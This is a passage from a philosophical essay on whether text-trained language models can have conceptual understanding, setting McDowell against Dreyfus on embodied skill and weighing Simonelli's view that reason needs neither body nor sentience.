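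The first condition clearly applies to a model in ordinary use, since nothing it writes to the woman about her cough affects whether it continues to exist. These seem right as conditions on being alive, but they are more doubtful as conditions on weighing reasons, and the second conflicts with McDowell's account of upbringing. The girl didn't generate the norm that red things aren't green all over. She learned it from her father, and it is a norm for her because she can now see its point.

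### Dreyfus against McDowell on the skilled body

Hubert Dreyfus thought that McDowell gave thinking too large a part in human life. If he is right, lacking a body matters more than it does on McDowell's view. According to Dan Zahavi in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, Dreyfus argued in 2005 that perception can't be conceptual throughout, because people share many skills for getting around with infants and higher animals. McDowell replied in "What Myth?" (2007), and Dreyfus answered the same year in *The return of the myth of the mental*, saying that when we are fully absorbed in a skill, its content is "non-conceptual, non-propositional, non-rational and non-linguistic". On his account, we can watch what we are doing while we learn or when something goes wrong, but watching reduces an expert to someone merely competent.

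One of Dreyfus's examples was Chuck Knoblauch, who played second base for the New York Yankees. Knoblauch began to think about his throws to first base and started to miss. He could still throw well on difficult plays that left him no time to think.

McDowell denies that the example counts against him. Knoblauch's mistake was to attend to the movements that make up a throw, and an expert who does that usually spoils the throw. But when he threw without thinking about his arm, he was still throwing to first base, and would have said so. McDowell also compares a person catching a frisbee with a dog catching one. Their movements may be similar, but the person has a concept of what she is doing. In a passage quoted in *Agent and Person*, he says that someone who acts for a reason need not reflect on it, as long as she could. He thinks Dreyfus finds reason missing from skill only because Dreyfus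 assumes that using reason always means standing back from a situation and applying general rules to it. McDowell sees practical wisdom as a response to the particular case.

McDowell is more convincing about ball games than about the skills that people and animals share. A woman keeps her balance on a wet floor by making dozens of adjustments that she couldn't name afterwards. McDowell can say that she knew she was walking to the door. That is true of the walk as a whole, but it hardly shows that her concepts were involved in each adjustment, so Dreyfus could still be right about the adjustments.

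The dispute bears on machines because Dreyfus was also the best-known philosophical critic of early artificial intelligence. He argued that experts don't follow rules, so programmers can't write their skill down as rules. For example, a strong chess player just sees which moves are worth considering. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, think Dreyfus missed the possibility that a machine could use experts' skill without anyone putting it into rules. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, stored 700,000 games by grandmasters. When it recognised a position from one of them, it checked which moves players had made there, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. Martin and Williams suggest that these stored games were an early relative of today's language models, which learn from a record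 of what people wrote.

This is a good reply to the claim that machines can't make use of unspoken skill. However, Martin and Williams also note that the computer and the people who worked with it might all have been unable to explain a move that came from the stored games. McDowell would distinguish the computer from a grandmaster here, since a grandmaster who moved instantly could still say what the move threatened. Human writing, unlike Deep Blue's stored games, contains explanations as well as moves. A model that learns from chess commentary may therefore be able to produce an explanation of why a knight belongs in the centre, and one can then ask whether that explanation had anything to do with its choice.

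Text records least about the skills Dreyfus cared about most, such as keeping one's balance on a wet floor. If he is right that such skills support everything else we do, text leaves out the foundation, and only something like a robot could acquire it. If McDowell is right, a robot that walked perfectly would still have to know what it was doing. It could move without deliberating, as Knoblauch did when he threw, as long as it could afterwards say where it was going and take account of an objection.

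### Reason without sentience

Simonelli opposes all this most directly, claiming that a text-trained model could have conceptual understanding without any awareness. This claim implies that reason requires neither a body nor feelings, and that cameras and arms are useful additions that give a model more to think about. It fits Brandom's theory of observation, on which observing requires only reliable responses and a mastery of inferences. A camera could provide the responses without anyone seeing anything.

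Boyle's argument doesn't refute this. His two problems are about how reason and animal life could make up one creature, so they don't arise for a thinker with no animal life. At most, Boyle gives us grounds for thinking that Simonelli's thinker would understand "red" or "hungry" differently from the way people do. That difference matters for those two words, but much less for "square root".

People can also have reasons that they can't feel. A few people are born unable to feel pain, and they often injure themselves badly as children. Somebody has to teach them to look for burns that other people would notice at once, but they can still learn that a burn is a reason to see a doctor. An adult who has learned this and goes to the hospital is responding to a reason as much as any other patient.

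McDowell could reply that such a person still wants to be well, so the burn matters to her even if it doesn't hurt. This seems the better argument for a living body. Sensations may be only one way of finding out about a burn, but without something like wanting or needing, it is hard to see why the burn would be a reason for *her* to do anything. The argument is weaker for reasons to believe something. If the June test fails, that is a reason to doubt the agent's plan, whatever the agent needs. Believing does seem to require caring, in some sense, whether one is right, since somebody wholly indifferent to that would only be reciting. Simonelli and McDowell would have to disagree about whether a steady tendency to check and correct oneself is enough for that kind of caring, or whether it also takes a creature that can want something. McDowell hasn't given an argument on this question.
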